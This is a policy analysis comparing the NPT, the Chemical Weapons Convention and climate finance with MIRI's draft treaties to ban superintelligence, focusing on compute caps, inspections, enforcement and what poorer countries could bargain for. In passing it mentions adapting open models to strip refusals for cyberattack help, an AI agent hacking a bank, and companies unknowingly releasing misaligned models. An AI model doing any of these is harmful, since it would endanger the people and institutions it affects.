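The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members keep these promises. Each member without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors measure the material, seal it, monitor it with cameras, and compare what they find with the country's records. They aim to notice quickly if enough material for one bomb goes missing. The agency puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the same five states have vetoes.

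In the 1980s Iraq passed these inspections while it worked on a bomb at sites it had not declared. The agency did not learn how far Iraq had got until after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 its board approved an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, but each country decides whether to accept it. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civilian facilities to open to inspectors.

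### India's refusal and the complaints of non-aligned states

India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first nuclear bomb two years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would have let China keep its weapons while forbidding India from building its own. Indian negotiators wanted the five nuclear-armed states to stop making weapons at the same time as everyone else. In 1967 India's ambassador, V. C. Trivedi, said that countries with civilian nuclear programmes might tolerate apartheid in weapons but not in economic and peaceful development.

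India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it exploded what it called a peaceful device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and in 1998 it tested weapons openly. Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister that year, defended the tests in an article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid". The charge of apartheid was convenient for a government that wanted a bomb, but India was asking for equal treatment, not for the exemption that poorer countries received in the climate treaties.

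Many non-aligned states joined the treaty and then complained that the five nuclear-weapon states had not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. The world had 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to research cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). That is far below the peak of around 70,000 in the 1980s, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

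Non-aligned states also object that export controls restrict the civilian technology that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to supply India with this technology even though it had never joined the treaty, so India got much of the treaty's benefit without its duties. In 2017, 122 countries adopted another treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

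### Did the treaty slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the treaty with a central role in preventing proliferation but finds much less progress on disarmament.

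The small number of nuclear states does not prove that the Non-Proliferation Treaty worked, because countries that never wanted a bomb had little reason to refuse to sign. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that countries that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The United States also discouraged proliferation through its alliances, protecting South Korea and Taiwan and pressing both to abandon secret weapons work. The treaty probably slowed proliferation, though nobody can say by how much.

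### The review conference of 2026

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it and, if they all agree, adopt a final document. They last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that no three conferences in a row had failed before.

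The 2026 NPT Review Conference failed to reach agreement largely because of one sentence, that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on it. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also deadlocked over a single regional issue.

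Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for resisting serious talk about disarmament. The dispute over Iran prevented a final document, but this resistance explains why the draft had so little in it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what the negotiators removed or weakened, including the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The five had quarrelled openly about one another's arsenals, but Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific commitments. Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and three other countries complained afterwards that they had expected more flexibility from the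 five.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The next review is not until 2031.

### Two draft bans on superintelligence

Two texts adapt arms control to AI in detail. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a second version, also written at MIRI, that shares much of the wording but would be governed differently.

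Both drafts ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the same cap Miotti proposed, including for the United States and China. Developers may not use more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval, while smaller ones are unrestricted. The drafts also restrict research into better training methods and chips, since otherwise training a dangerous model would take less compute every year.

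Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared building where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so nobody could easily break the ban with unmonitored chips. But the same 16 chips could perform 10^22 operations in 18 days.

Unlike Miotti's draft, both proposals would let people keep using models trained before the ban. An American company could therefore keep selling a model trained with more than 10^24 operations, while an Indian company could not train an equal one. This resembles the NPT's 1967 cut-off date. The inequality would shrink if existing models were already dangerous, because Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty would then have to control their use as well.

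### Who would govern the ban

The draft treaty would set up an agency in which every member had a vote. Its 15-seat council would have five permanent members, the five with nuclear privileges under the NPT, and ten elected from different regions. No member would have a veto, and a majority would decide most questions, so the elected members could outvote the permanent ones. Members would pay according to a scale based on UN contributions, which would keep Kenya's share small.

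In the MIRI agreement, the council at first consists of only the United States and China. Each has a veto, and together they pay the whole regular budget and decide whether to admit other members. According to MIRI's *Summary*, amendments require only the council's consensus. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects who leads in AI and allows quick decisions. But *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a UN estimate that in 2024 only seven states belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred belonged to none. A two-member council would again exclude most governments.

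The two-member council would be especially hard for India to accept. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve in writing before any training run above 10^22 operations. A university can own enough chips for a run that size, so one in Bangalore might need a Chinese official's signature for a fairly modest project. The NPT never gave China a veto over Indian laboratories, and India still rejected it, partly because it gave China a privilege that India lacked.

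Both drafts provide for challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Under the draft treaty, a majority of the council can order one. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China must both agree, so each could block an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well. The MIRI agreement also provides protection and asylum for whistleblowers. American satellites and spies might reassure the US government about China, but Kenya has no comparable means of checking on either country.

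### Sanctions and the use of force

Under the draft treaty, a council that finds a violation can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Members should normally try trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and appeal to the UN Security Council, first. A strike must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain its purpose and may not annex territory or change the government.

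Any member with credible evidence may strike without the council's permission, and the council reviews the strike only afterwards. In practice, only members with the bombers or hackers to carry out a strike can use this right. The United States could strike a data centre in Kenya, but few governments could strike one in Virginia, and none could expect to go unpunished.

The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about how far ahead of an attack a state may act. Training a model is not an armed attack in any usual sense. Members could agree not to treat such strikes as aggression, but the draft would also allow strikes on countries that never joined and so never agreed to this.

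*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent and claims that "This method has worked before." The events of 2026 make Iran a weak example. The United States and Israel attacked again in February, the American delegate complained in May that Iran was refusing inspectors access, and the attacks became part of the quarrel that ended the review conference. Britain's delegate said Iran had failed to cooperate fully for more than two decades, so the problem predates the strikes, but they did not settle it.

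### What countries without frontier AI would get

Members of either arrangement could keep using existing AI. Under the draft treaty, they could also buy AI chips from one another, and regulators would normally approve these sales. Both drafts allow special permission for larger training runs in fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles.

In a post on the forum LessWrong, MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would also give lower-income ones technical help and share the costs of monitoring. These offers are sensible, but the draft treaty leaves contributions for such help voluntary. Article IV of the NPT at least makes civilian technology part of the bargain, and non-aligned states still complain about what they received. A finance minister from a country like Zambia would want access to the clusters and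 the funding written into the treaty.

The penalties for staying out are more definite. The draft treaty would normally deny non-members all AI chips and chipmaking machines. It would also require permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in most phones and laptops. A poor country might join mainly to keep importing ordinary computers, whatever it thinks of superintelligence.

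### A coalition without every country

Although superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, MIRI thinks a ban could work without every country's signature. Its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips.
2. Very few companies can make those chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for printing them.
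3. The United States, China and their main partners could therefore deny chips to outsiders and monitor anyone who rents theirs.
4. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.
5. Outsiders could then not train a frontier model in a reasonable time, and the coalition could stop any that tried.

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir objects that AI is much harder to control than nuclear material because data, algorithms, chips and talent are spread around the world. He notes that within a year of the US tightening its chip controls, the Chinese company SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. This is good evidence that a coalition without China would fail, but MIRI's coalition includes China. Amir also doubts that the US and China would trust each other enough to stop,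 which is a more serious objection because the plan depends on both.

Better training methods could also weaken the treaty. If they keep cutting the compute needed as fast as they have since 2012, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in 18 days. The treaty's restrictions on research should prevent this among members, but countries outside it could continue the research. MIRI replies that a country with few chips would need many years to make that much progress. That seems plausible, because researchers need a lot of compute to test new methods, though one lucky discovery could shorten the time.

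If MIRI is right, Malawi's signature would make little difference to safety, while India's would matter much more because India has engineers, data centres and a national AI programme.

### Four kinds of treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a closer precedent for a worldwide ban than either the climate treaties or the NPT:

| | Climate treaties | NPT | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI agreement |
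|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Greenhouse gas emissions | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Large training runs and some AI research |
| Who is exempt | Nobody entirely, but poorer countries have lighter duties | Five states that had tested by 1967 | Nobody | Nobody, but existing models stay in use |
| What is promised in return | Money and technology | Civilian nuclear power and talks on disarmament | Peaceful trade in chemicals and help against attack | Continued use of AI under supervision |
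| How cheating is found | Countries' own reports, which experts review | IAEA inspections and national intelligence | Inspections, including challenge inspections | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence |
| What happens to a state that refuses | Nothing under the treaties | Restricted nuclear trade, and perhaps sanctions if it builds a bomb | Restricted trade in some chemicals | No AI chips, and sanctions or force if it pursues superintelligence |

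A ban on training advanced AI that applied equally to all countries, including the countries leading in AI, would differ from both the NPT, which exempts the strongest states, and common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), which requires less of the poorest. India could not complain that China was allowed to build systems that India was not, and American senators could not object, as they did before Kyoto, that China had escaped the limits.

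India's record suggests that equality matters to it. It refused the NPT but joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, each of which bans a whole class of weapons for every member. It declared about 1,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and finished destroying them under inspection in 2009. The comparison is imperfect because India gave up less by renouncing these weapons than it would have by renouncing nuclear weapons, which are far more useful for deterring China.

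Equal rules also need inspectors. The biological convention has none, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The chemical convention created an inspectorate, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

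Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. Scher and colleagues modelled their proposed inspections on these, but theirs need the consent of both the United States and China. The convention's rule would suit poorer countries better, since no single power could block an inspection of itself. However, members have never requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because publicly accusing another government is awkward.

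The nuclear model is better than climate policy at limiting what countries may build, because it does not exempt poor countries and it relies on inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has both advantages and does not exempt the most powerful countries either. But by the time it was signed in 1993, armies mostly saw little use for chemical weapons. Leading AI companies expect enormous profits from AI, so a ban that applied equally to every country would require them to give up far more.

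### Does fairness matter when survival is at stake?

According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaders who might reject a ban would be desperate to sign if they understood that superintelligence would kill them too. On this argument, they would not refuse just because other countries were better off.

The argument works if governments think disaster is nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might gamble if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, though they think those odds are badly wrong. But Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, which is much closer to 5 per cent than to certainty. A government could therefore understand the danger as well as many experts do and still hesitate to support the ban, especially if it thought the ban would keep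 its people poor.

Even near-certainty of catastrophe would not justify unfair terms. If survival matters enough that India should accept an American and Chinese veto, it also matters enough that the United States and China should give up that veto to get India's signature. They could share control without increasing the danger.

The usual reply to the survival argument is that countries do not keep unfair treaties. After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the NPT's five nuclear-armed members that it was wrong to expect others to honour their duties while neglecting disarmament themselves. The NPT's history supports her only in part. The treaty has 191 members by the UN's count, and only North Korea has announced that it was leaving, which it blamed on American threats. Most countries kept an unequal promise for half a century because they were safer if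 their neighbours kept it too.

Unfairness has lost the NPT some cooperation beyond the basic promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Brazil declared in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it has not accepted the IAEA's additional protocol, which provides for extra inspection visits. Scher and colleagues count 144 states that allow these visits, which leaves dozens that do not. Some of these have no nuclear industry, but Brazil enriches uranium.

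An AI ban could withstand much less of this resistance. Between 1970 and 2006, India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons for the first time, and the world survived. Scher and colleagues think that even one superintelligence would be too many, so a ban that did only as well as the NPT would fail by their standard. Inspectors would also need new powers as training methods changed, and governments that felt cheated could refuse each one, as Brazil did.

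The draft treaty's elected council would probably meet less of that resistance than a council of two. It need not be too slow for an emergency, because under both drafts the agency's head could immediately tighten the limits on training for thirty days, without waiting for the council to vote.

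## What could poorer countries demand in return, and with what leverage?

Poorer countries could ask for something in return for signing an AI limit, even one that bound every country equally. They have made such bargains in the climate talks for decades, but the payments have often come late or in a disappointing form.

### Climate promises and payments

At Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate projects in developing countries. By the OECD's count, they mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020 and first passed the target in 2022, with $115.9 billion. Because no country owed a fixed share of the total, no single country had defaulted when the money fell short.

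Governments had not agreed on what counted, either. Loans made up 69 per cent of the public money in 2022, and the OECD includes them at face value although borrowers have to repay them. If Kenya borrows $100 million for a wind farm at 2 per cent interest and repays it in equal instalments over 20 years, those repayments are worth about $76 million today at a market rate of 5 per cent, so the loan includes a gift of about $24 million. If private lenders would charge Kenya 10 per cent, the gift is about $48 million. The charity Oxfam, which tries to count only the gift, put the true total for 2022 at $28 billion to $35 billion.

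At the 2024 climate talks in Baku, developing countries asked for $1.3 trillion a year. They got a goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, which also counts loans and private investment. If prices rise by 2.5 per cent a year, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what $229 billion bought in 2024. India's delegate called the text an "optical illusion" minutes after the chair declared it adopted.

Island states had wanted money for climate damage since 1991, and governments agreed to create a loss and damage fund in 2022. By late 2025 they had pledged about $800 million and paid in roughly half of it. A widely cited estimate by the economists Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino puts such damage in developing countries at $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. The pledges are not annual, and they would cover about one day of that damage. Rich countries also insisted that paying into the fund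 implied no legal liability.

South Africa had more to offer, because it burns a lot of coal and could promise to burn less. In 2021 France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the EU offered it $8.5 billion over three to five years, only about 4 per cent of it in grants. South Africa estimated in its own plan that the transition would cost about $98 billion. Pledges later grew to $13.8 billion, but the United States withdrew in March 2025, which removed about $1 billion. By then well under a third of the money had arrived, mostly as loans to the treasury. South Africa also postponed closing three old coal plants until 2030.

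### The fund that paid for compliance

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has a much better record. China and India stayed out of the protocol until rich members agreed in 1990 to pay for poorer members' compliance. Both expected to make refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people, and using CFCs in them could have undone much of what the other countries achieved. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Each rich member owes a share based on the UN's scale of contributions, and most have paid. Seven rich and seven developing countries run the fund, and decisions need a majority in each group as well as two-thirds overall.

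The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of obeying the treaty. For a factory, the sum is roughly:

payment = (extra equipment + extra running costs for a limited time − savings) × share that rich-country companies do not own

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that an Indian factory making 200,000 refrigerators a year has to give up CFCs. New equipment costs $1.5 million, but $0.3 million of that replaces machines the factory would have bought anyway. The new parts add $1.50 to each refrigerator, or $0.3 million over a year. The extra cost is therefore $1.5 million. If an American company owns a fifth of the factory, the fund pays the other four-fifths of that cost, or $1.2 million.

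An AI fund could follow the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund and pay countries what it costs them to comply. Kenya could then get perhaps a few million dollars a year for inspectors and for monitoring equipment in its data centres. Malawi would get almost nothing, because a cap on frontier training would require almost nothing of it. India could ask for much more, including compensation for a company such as Sarvam if the cap outlawed a model it had already begun to train. As a precedent, the Multilateral Fund agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants.

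Paying countries to give something up can also encourage them to start doing it. Under a Kyoto Protocol carbon-credit scheme, factories in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant. The credits sold for many times the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories appear to have made more refrigerant to produce more waste. The EU stopped accepting these credits in 2013. If an AI fund paid for each cancelled training run, companies would have a reason to announce runs they never meant to carry out. Governments could avoid this by paying only for projects that existed before the talks began.

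### What an AI bargain could contain

The extra cost of obeying a cap is so small for most poorer countries that they would want other things as well:

- Access: low prices for AI systems that the treaty permits, with a guarantee that no foreign government will cut them off.
- Computing centres: chips that several countries own and share.
- Money: grants for inspectors, teachers, electricity and internet connections.
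- Technology: model weights, training methods and help in adapting them to local languages.
- Seats: votes in the body that sets the limit and reviews it.

Computing centres are the most visible thing poorer countries could demand, but they may not be the most useful. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet and that trained researchers leave for better pay and equipment abroad. A government might therefore gain more from internet cables and researchers' salaries than from a computing centre that few of its citizens could use.

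### The offers of 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund on AI in New Delhi in February. The United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment* gives his target as $3 billion, for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems. He described the sum as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's yearly revenue. It is under 50 cents for each person in the developing world, and would buy 100,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each if the fund bought nothing else.

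The idea came from a UN advisory body, according to the South Centre, a Geneva think tank founded by developing countries. In a 2025 report on voluntary financing, Guterres described the purpose as a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country. Poorer countries could benefit from the fund without accepting limits or giving up anything else, but rich countries would have less reason to pay because they would get no promise in return.

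In July Guterres said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. On 23 November he and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, closed an AI safety summit in Bridgetown with a call to action. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that the call contains no firm financial commitments and names no donors for the fund. The fund will also lose its main advocate when Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes.

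Participants in Bridgetown also proposed regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This too is only a proposal, and the summit was never meant to negotiate rules, as the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*.

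The UN's capacity-building network already has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Guterres said that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had never before joined a discussion of AI. But the Dialogue has no power to set a limit, so a place there is worth much less than a vote on a cap.

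China has offered more that countries can use immediately. Besides the help that Xi Jinping promised BRICS, it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026), *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. The organisation may achieve little, but China's open-weight models are already on servers in Nairobi and Dhaka. China did not require those countries to accept a limit first, and it cannot take the copies back.

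### Refusing in the climate talks and refusing over AI

Rich countries cannot stop global warming without China and India, so a refusal by either hurts everyone else. Even South Africa could get an offer of billions to close coal plants.

Kenya has no such threat to make over AI, since it could not build a frontier system with or without a treaty. The United States and China could together cap training and deny chips to any country that stayed out. The countries with real power to refuse would be those with money, engineers or large data centres, such as India and the United Arab Emirates. A poor country could still threaten to rent land and power to a reckless developer, but it would be more likely to get sanctions than money.

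Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries of the Global South matter more than they appear to. They name data centres, the human work that goes into training, the adaptation of open models, and votes in international bodies. They want to prevent a catastrophe, not to win concessions, but anything that makes a country important to safety could also strengthen its position in a negotiation.

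### Data centres and data work

Developers can train a model far from its users, because training does not require the constant exchange of data with them that a chatbot does. Abungu and colleagues therefore expected some training to move to countries with cheap land and governments eager for investment. Those governments could require reports of large training runs, send inspectors at random and make data centres check who their customers are.

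Data centres still give a few poorer countries leverage. Abungu and colleagues noted that Amazon and Microsoft each planned more than a gigawatt of data centres in India, and Google has since announced a campus of about that size in Visakhapatnam. But they assumed 10 megawatts was enough to train the most capable models, which is too little for a frontier model in 2026. Most of the countries that qualified under that assumption no longer do.

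Countries that host data centres also compete for them. If Malaysia required strict inspections or asked for a share of the computing time, a developer could go to Indonesia. Host governments would have much more influence if they agreed on the same terms, but each would be tempted to offer developers a better deal. The United States also has leverage over these data centres through its chip export licences.

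The argument that data work gives poorer countries leverage has weakened the most over time. In 2023 companies relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they chose. Much of the lower-paid work went to countries such as Kenya, where the contractor Sama reportedly paid $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggested that governments raise wages and taxes in the industry, which would protect workers and make it more expensive to build very capable AI.

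Higher wages may well be fair, but they would hardly slow developers down. If 10,000 people did this work for $15 a day, 250 days a year, doubling their pay would add $37.5 million a year. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that the largest training runs will cost $1 billion by 2027. Developers also need these workers less than they did, because they now use AI models to judge answers and train models on mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark. DeepSeek's R1 model of 2025 learned to reason largely in this way. Abungu and colleagues foresaw this possibility and conceded that it would undermine their point.

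Making human feedback expensive could also make models less safe, because developers use it partly to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. A company that wanted to save money might release a model with less safety training. Abungu and colleagues assume that companies would not knowingly release a badly misaligned model, but a company can release one without realizing it.

### Adapting open models

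The point about open models looks stronger now. Abungu and colleagues described how developers can change what a published model does by training it a little further, at low cost. One of their examples was Vicuna, a small model from 2023 that its makers built from Meta's LLaMA and 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated its answers at 92 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Abungu and colleagues acknowledged that such ratings were unreliable, because models like Vicuna often copied ChatGPT's confident style but lacked its knowledge.

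Developers in poorer countries can now get close to the frontier without imitating a closed model, because Chinese open-weight models are only months behind it. A programmer in Lagos can adapt one to answer farmers' questions in Yoruba, and someone could use similar methods to remove its refusals to help with a cyberattack. Abungu and colleagues proposed that governments require those who adapt the most advanced models to assess the risks, and to get approval before release when the risk is high. They admitted that many governments lack the staff to enforce this, though they thought India and Singapore could.

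A country's cooperation would help here, but the country couldn't demand much in return. A programmer stopped by Nigeria's inspectors could do the same work elsewhere, such as in Lisbon or Toronto. The publisher of a model's weights has far more control over the danger than any government that regulates users afterwards.

### Votes and the belief that AI is essential

The most durable argument Abungu and colleagues make is about votes, and their best example comes from medicine. A 1994 trade agreement required countries to protect drug patents for 20 years, and during the AIDS epidemic many African patients could not afford the patented drugs. The African group at the World Trade Organization campaigned with countries such as Brazil and India to put public health before patents. In 2001 all the organization's members accepted that governments could license other companies to make patented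 drugs and decide for themselves when to do so.

Moral pressure was important, but so was an alternative supplier. In early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year's AIDS treatment for $350, when the patented drugs cost over $10,000. Chinese open-weight models now give poorer countries a similar advantage in dealing with American companies. That advantage would shrink if the United States and China agreed on a cap, because they would then share an interest in making everyone else comply. Poorer countries will probably get better terms if they negotiate before the two agree.

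The drug case also shows that winning a rule may not be enough. A further decision in 2003 let countries without drug factories import copies, but it required so much paperwork that Rwanda is the only country known to have done so. A treaty clause that promised access to AI "on request" could be just as hard to use.

In 2026 there is plenty of interest in using these votes. Gill said that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September, compared with about 50 a year earlier. Some poorer countries also want controls. Kenya and South Africa endorsed a call by Finland and Norway to explore an international institution for this purpose, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The institution could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passed certain capability thresholds.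 The call also asks for access to expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions. It does not ask anyone to stop training, but it goes further than most of South Africa's fellow BRICS members have gone.

Abungu and colleagues worry that if poorer countries' governments come to believe that highly capable AI is essential to development, they may instead use their votes to support weak international rules, relax their own rules and compete to host training. The paper compares this with India at the 2015 Paris climate talks, where Narendra Modi argued that developing countries needed room to grow and helped win them lighter obligations. By 2026 this belief about AI was common. The main declaration of February's AI summit in New Delhi, which 92 countries had signed by March, is mostly about access, skills and growth, though it has a section on secure and trusted AI. Mottley wants to keep frontier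 models under human control, but also wants every country to be able to "build, test and use" AI on its own terms.

Abungu and colleagues recommend including poorer countries in talks from the start and informing their officials about the risks as well as the benefits. Bargaining for compensation could work against this, because a minister who wants a large payment for giving up future AI has to argue that the AI would have been very valuable. If voters believe her, she may find it hard to sign an agreement, however large the payment.

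### Why a promise to share later may not be believed

Some proposals would let rich countries or companies develop AI first and share the gains afterwards. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any extreme profits, for example those above 1 per cent of the world's output. It costs a company little to sign while such profits are unlikely, which makes the idea attractive. The difficulty comes when the money is due:

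1. A poorer country accepts a limit or admits inspectors today, in return for benefits in ten years.
2. By then the leading countries are richer and further ahead, and no longer need much from it.
3. They would therefore lose little by breaking the promise.
4. The poorer country can foresee this, so it gives the promise little weight.

Elections further reduce the value of promised payments. Suppose donors promise $10 billion, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a new government cancels whatever it has not yet paid. Leaving interest aside, $1 billion a year for ten years, starting next year, is worth $5.9 billion on average. If the same ten payments start only in the sixth year, they are worth $3.5 billion. If donors pay everything at signing, the promise is worth the full $10 billion. The 10 per cent is a guess, but the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice in less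 than ten years.

Step 2 is weaker when donors continue to need something from the recipients. The Multilateral Fund kept its donors for decades partly because they needed China and India to phase out one chemical after another. An AI treaty would also depend on India's cooperation every year, because inspectors would return and the cap would change. It would require very little from Malawi, so Malawi has the most reason to ask for payment at the start.

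### Payment in advance and guaranteed access

Paying everything at once creates the opposite risk, that the recipient takes the money and stops cooperating. Donors could instead put the whole sum into a World Bank account before the treaty took effect. The bank would release part of it each year after inspectors had visited, and no parliament could cancel the rest. Donors could afford to do this with a fund of $3 billion. The arrangement works better for funding inspectors and cables than for funding chips, which soon need replacing.

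Guaranteed access is harder to secure. Claude Fable 5 went offline because of an order from the US government, so a contract with Anthropic alone would not have protected a foreign hospital's access. A treaty would have to bind the US government too. It could allow the government to shut off a model abroad only for a fault that also led it to shut off the model at home.

Developers could also place copies of permitted models in shared regional centres, so that countries would keep access even if a company in California cancelled their accounts. But each extra copy adds a risk of theft, and it would soon be out of date without updates. For models that could help with cyberattacks, governments would probably prefer servers that the developer keeps locked and maintains.

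Mottley has asked that buyers be able to switch off AI they have bought, as a condition of purchase. She also thinks an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. Both measures would cost careful companies little, and a small state could ask for them in its own contracts without waiting for a treaty.

### A right to leave if the money stops

Under the 1990 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that cannot comply because the promised money or technology has not arrived can notify the other members. They must then decide what to do, and in the meantime they cannot start proceedings against it for breaking the rules, which gives donors a strong reason to pay.

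A similar right in an AI treaty would be dangerous if it released India from the cap, because one training run might do irreversible harm. It would give Malawi almost no leverage, because no other country would fear its departure. The treaty should instead penalize countries that fail to pay. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that falls two years behind with its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. A treaty could similarly suspend a late payer's vote on the AI council.

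Poorer countries could also demand money that is collected before it reaches a national budget. The UN's Adaptation Fund received 2 per cent of the credits from the carbon scheme that paid for destroying HFC-23, without any parliament voting on it each year. A 1 per cent levy on AI chips would raise $3 billion for every $300 billion of sales. But the revenue would fall if chip sales fell, just as the Adaptation Fund's credits lost most of their value when the carbon market declined after 2011.

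Poorer countries' safest source of continuing leverage may be a vote on exceptions to the cap on training runs. Both MIRI drafts allow exceptions for larger runs, for example in medicine, and rich countries would want many of them. If each exception needed a majority of poorer members as well as a majority of richer ones, as spending does in the Multilateral Fund, poorer members could refuse new exceptions until everyone had paid. A refusal would leave the cap in place, so it would not add to the danger from AI, though patients in poor and rich countries might wait longer for a drug.

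The United States and China would be reluctant to share that power. They could probably enforce a cap without Kenya or Malawi, but it would be much harder without India, the Gulf states and the other countries where developers want to build. Poorer countries would therefore need some of those governments on their side. India led the developing countries in Paris, but it could also make its own deal, as it did in 2008 when nuclear exporters agreed to supply it even though it had not joined the NPT.
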